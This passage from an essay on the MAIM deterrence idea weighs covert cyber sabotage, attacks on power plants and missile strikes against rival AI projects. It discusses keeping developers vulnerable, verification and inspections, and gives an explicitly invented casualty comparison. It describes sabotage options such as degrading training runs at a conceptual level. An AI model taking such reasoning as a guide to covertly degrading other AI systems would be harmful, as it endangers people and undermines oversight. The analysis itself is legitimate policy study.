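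This might not happen to every state at once. If an advanced cyber power can get into a rival's network but a weaker one can't, missile strikes may be the weaker one's only option. They add that states have carried out relatively few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wars between capable opponents. Cyber sabotage may therefore be a weaker alternative to strikes than MAIM assumes, even before developers improve their defences.

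Supporters of MAIM want developers to stay vulnerable for this reason. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests to those who prefer MAIM that developers should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see their work and stop it without missiles.

But if a developer left itself open to foreign governments, criminals could also steal a dangerous model from it, and so could the rival that MAIM is supposed to restrain. After the Hugging Face incident, companies also have reason to protect themselves against each other's test systems. A developer that refused to do so would risk its customers' safety for the sake of a diplomatic arrangement that those customers may not know about.

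A partial solution would be to protect an AI project against theft but leave it open to interruption. A developer could guard the model's weights as closely as possible while leaving exposed a power line that serves only the data centre. A rival could then stop the work without stealing anything, though cutting the line would be an obvious attack and the developer could repair it. This would preserve a less violent option than a missile strike, but without the deniability that makes covert sabotage attractive.

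### The rule that a rival would claim

MAIM improves on Stuxnet in being a publicly stated rule that applies to all sides, including its authors' own country. Stuxnet's makers never said what rule they were following. Many writers in the debate expect China to be the attacker because they assume that the United States is ahead. Delaney adds that Russia may have even more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete. An American who supports the rule has to accept that it could permit Chinese or Russian sabotage of a company in California.

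If each state decides for itself what counts as an "aggressive bid", the rule permits sabotage of almost any successful rival. A narrower rule could limit sabotage to projects that inspectors had found to be running fully automated AI research and that had refused an order to stop. A state would find this rule easier to accept if it were the target, but the rule requires inspectors.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state must see inside a project to know when its threat applies, yet is supposed to gain that access by making the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with espionage and vague warnings, then develop more precise rules through talks and verification. This partly answers the objection, but states would still have to get through the early period,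 when they would know least about each other's projects and be most likely to attack the wrong one.

MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe buildings much more easily than they can judge how automated a company's research has become. But an earlier line covers many more harmless projects, so the just cause for attacking any one of them is weaker. A state could reasonably agree to such limits in a treaty, but it would find it harder to justify sabotaging a data centre just because it is large.

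Other researchers at RAND want to rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient so that rivals gained less by attacking it, which is nearly the opposite of keeping AI projects vulnerable. A country can make itself more resilient without harming anybody, but a rival that fears domination might be alarmed to lose its last means of stopping a project.

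### An invented comparison of three attacks

Suppose a government wants to delay a rival's AI project by 12 months and has three options. It can covertly degrade training runs. It can use code to disable a power plant that supplies both the project's data centre and 200,000 homes. Or it can fire missiles at the data centre, which is in a desert, serves no outside customers and has a handful of staff on duty. The numbers are invented.

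| | Covert degradation | Cyberattack on the power plant | Strike on the remote site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months gained per attack | 1.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Attacks needed | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Expected direct deaths per attack | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Services lost | None at first | Power to 200,000 homes for two days each time | None outside the project |
| Chance of war per attack | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

The figure for deaths from covert degradation is based on an assumed 1 in 2,000 chance that each attack leads the developer to release a model whose hidden defect kills 1,000 people.

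If war is left out, the strike is the least harmful. It kills 2 people on average, compared with 4 for the eight acts of covert sabotage and 36 for the twelve attacks on the power plant. The strike kills the fewest people mainly because the site is nearly empty and one attack is enough.

Now suppose that a war would kill 10,000 people. If *n* is the number of attacks needed, *a* the expected direct deaths per attack, *w* the chance that one attack starts a war and *W* the deaths in that war, the expected total is roughly

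*n* × (*a* + *w* × *W*).

This gives 12 deaths for covert degradation, 156 for the power plant and 202 for the strike, so the strike falls from first place to last. The strike would rank above covert degradation only if its chance of starting a war were below 0.1 per cent.

The ranking changes again if the developer tests its models badly. If each covert attack has a 3 per cent chance of leading to the release of the defective model, expected direct deaths rise to 30 per attack and the total to 248. Covert degradation is then the worst option, and the attack on the power plant is the best.

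| Assumptions | Least harmful | Middle | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of war | Strike | Covert degradation | Power plant |
| Risk of war as in the table | Covert degradation | Power plant | Strike |
| Same risk of war, but poor testing of models | Power plant | Strike | Covert degradation |

Whether cyber sabotage is ethically preferable to a military strike depends on where the site is, who relies on it or its products, how long each attack delays the project, and how the victim is likely to respond.

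The risk of war matters most, because a war between the United States and China could kill far more than 10,000 people. If it killed 10 million, a strike with a 2 per cent chance of starting it would amount to 200,000 expected deaths, and whether the data centre had five people in it or five hundred would hardly affect the total. Between nuclear powers, covert sabotage is therefore probably less harmful than a missile strike, if it carries a much smaller risk of war. Eight covert attacks, each with a 0.25 per cent chance of starting a war, would together be about as dangerous as the strike. The later attacks would probably be riskier than the first, because the rival would by then be looking for a saboteur.
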